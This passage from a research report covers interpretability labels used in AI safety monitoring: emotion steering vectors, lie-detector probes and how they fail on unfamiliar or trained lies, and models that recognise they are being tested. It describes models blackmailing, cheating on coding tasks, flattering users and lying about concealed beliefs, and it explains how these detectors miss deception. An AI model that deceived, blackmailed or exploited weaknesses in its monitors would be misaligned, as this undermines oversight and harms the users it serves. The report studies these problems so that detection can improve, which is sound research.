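Labels taken from stories about fictional people thus predicted how steering would change the assistant's own behavior. Runs without steering also provide some evidence. Across six versions of the scenario, with 50 runs each, the "desperate" vector tended to be more active in the versions that led to more blackmail. An analyst who dismissed the vector as a feature of fiction would have been falsely reassured. But treating every activation as a danger sign would cause false alarms, because the vector is also active when a user writes about losing a job and facing eviction.

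Steering towards a feature with a pleasant label can have harmful effects. Steering towards "calm" reduced blackmail but made the model more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Steering towards "loving" led it to encourage a user who believed that their paintings predicted disasters. The choice of measure can also hide harm. Strongly suppressing "calm" often led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which does not count as blackmail.

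The vectors can still reveal something the text does not. In coding tasks designed to have no honest solution, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the "desperate" vector was strongly suppressed and about 70% when it was strongly amplified. In one of the amplified runs, the text contained no clear sign of desperation.

### Lie detectors on unfamiliar lies

To detect lying itself, researchers more often train a probe than look for a single latent. The probe's direction is a feature in this report's sense, and its label is "lie" or "deception". A common score for probes is AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

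*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The experiment used a small model and only 12 facts per subject. The lies may also have shared a template, in which case the probe could have detected the form of the answers.

Probes for deception generalize less well to a new kind of lie than to a new subject. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes scored 1.000 on data like their training data, where honest and deceptive examples contained identical answers and differed only in the instructions. On unfamiliar examples of the same type, four of the five scored above 0.95. On role-played scenarios, where the deception was in the answer itself, the best score was 0.706. An earlier probe had reached 0.964 on those scenarios in a much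 larger model, so model size may explain part of the difference.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what probes may be detecting instead of lies. They gave three models 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Most earlier probes did well when the true answers came from the assistant and the false ones from the personas. But such a probe could simply be detecting the persona, so the researchers also placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt.

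They built three further tests, each of which separates truth from something that usually goes with it. One asks for a sum with the answer in square brackets, then compares a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data for the probe | Persona and assistant prompts | Same persona prompt | Bracket test |
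|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' own mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score near 0 means the probe nearly always ranks the two answers in the wrong order. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on the bracket test, which suggests they partly detect whether an answer follows instructions. The labels "honest" and "compliant" would have fit much of their training data equally well.

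The new probe's training mixture included questions that the model was told to answer wrongly, so answering truthfully meant disobeying. That explains its success with the brackets, but it also did best on the personas, where its direction still tracked the ordinary assistant's beliefs when the prompt called for others. Lampinen and colleagues had found a truth direction that flipped during long conversations, and nobody has tested the new probe in those. There may be other confusions too. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three extra tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt.

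In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute studied lies that come from training. They fine-tuned 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief that the user is a woman. One model used feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French, then denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning showed that it held the belief.

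The researchers tested two probes and a classifier that uses the model's answers to unrelated questions. On prompted lies, the three had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85. On trained lies, the figures fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, even though the researchers had trained each detector afresh on the model it was tested on. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the belief.

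Part of the failure came from the alarm threshold. One probe still tended to rank the trained lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.52. The researchers had set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, and it was badly placed for these models. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how an earlier study set its threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive replies caught from at least 96% to 73.2%.

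They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other tools. This matters most when a detector raises no alarm. An alarm can at least prompt an investigation, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the model is honest unless the detector has worked on the relevant kind of lie.

All these results depend on someone knowing which answers are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this is often unclear. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but surrounded the denial with descriptions of its posture and gaze, as if it were writing a story. If a detector doesn't flag this reply, it may have missed a lie, or it may be correct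 because the reply is fiction.

A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was another model, Qwen, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini believed that it was Qwen, its answer was false but honest. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid this problem by using the ordinary assistant's beliefs as the standard for lying. They argue that a false statement can harm users whatever caused it. This standard is reasonable for safety work, but it counts as lies some statements that an actor on stage could make without lying.

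### Models that recognise a test

Since a random sample may contain no dangerous situations, researchers often stage them. A capable model may notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 for the blackmail experiments because the final version was so aware of being tested that it never blackmailed anyone. A blackmail rate of zero could therefore give false reassurance about what the final version would do in a situation it thought was real.

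Smith and colleagues found that several Google models often judged prompts from the secret-agent benchmark implausible as real instructions. When asked who had probably written such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro frequently guessed an AI safety researcher. But these questions may have drawn the model's attention to something it would otherwise have ignored, so they don't show that it recognises the test when answering normally.

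A feature for "this is a test" could provide better evidence, but researchers would need to check its label carefully. A feature that responds to school exams and software tests may play no part in detecting that the model itself is being tested. Researchers could compare staged prompts with real ones on the same subject, and include some obvious tests that contain no temptation to misbehave. If the label is correct, the feature should be active on both the staged prompts and the obvious tests, and mostly inactive on the real prompts.

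Ablating the feature would then help to show whether it affects the model's behaviour, although ablation can have side effects and other components may compensate for the missing feature. If the model began to misbehave, it may have behaved well earlier because it recognised the test. Even a clear result would not establish how the model behaves in real use.

### Advice from each view

Suppose an analyst is deciding whether to use a "deception" feature to monitor the customer-service model. On the typical-role view, the analyst should sample real conversations where the feature is active, check what activates it and what it changes, and report the sample with the label. This takes relatively little work, but ordinary customer traffic may contain no strategic lies, so an accurate label can still be useless for the monitor's main purpose. The analyst can add staged lies, as Cooney and colleagues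 did, but has to judge how closely they resemble real ones.

Someone who holds the wiring view would trace what the feature reads and writes, including connections that no conversation in the sample has used. But two SAEs as large as the biggest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, on different layers, would have about 10¹⁵ possible connections between their latents, and reading one per second would take more than 35 million years. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents in each SAE would be active, leaving at most 90,000 connections. A computer can examine these, but only for a context that the analyst already has. Tracing connections is therefore better suited to explaining a known failure than to finding an unknown one.

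On the combined view, analysts should learn a feature's role in ordinary contexts and keep that label when the feature appears in an odd context or a fine-tuned copy. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they tracked GPT-4o's latents in misaligned copies. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise assume that emotion vectors keep their meaning when a model goes from predicting text to acting as an assistant. A constant label makes it possible to compare models, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a monitor still works, because a feature could still mean "deception" in a copy where it no longer activates during lies.

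On the view that training fixes a feature's function, the analyst should examine the training data and saved copies of the model. The early rise of the toxic persona latent shows how useful this can be. But training on the car examples rewarded bad car advice, not suggestions to rob a bank. If function comes from what training rewarded, those suggestions are a by-product, and a label describing only the function would omit the behaviour that most concerns the analyst.

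An analyst who judges a label by intended use can ask directly whether the feature suits the monitor's purpose. The answer depends on whose needs count, and two users can agree on every fact about the feature but disagree about which alarms are false. A novelist who asks for a flat-earther's speech wants false statements and would find an alarm at each one a nuisance, while a company that has promised not to publish misinformation may want those alarms.
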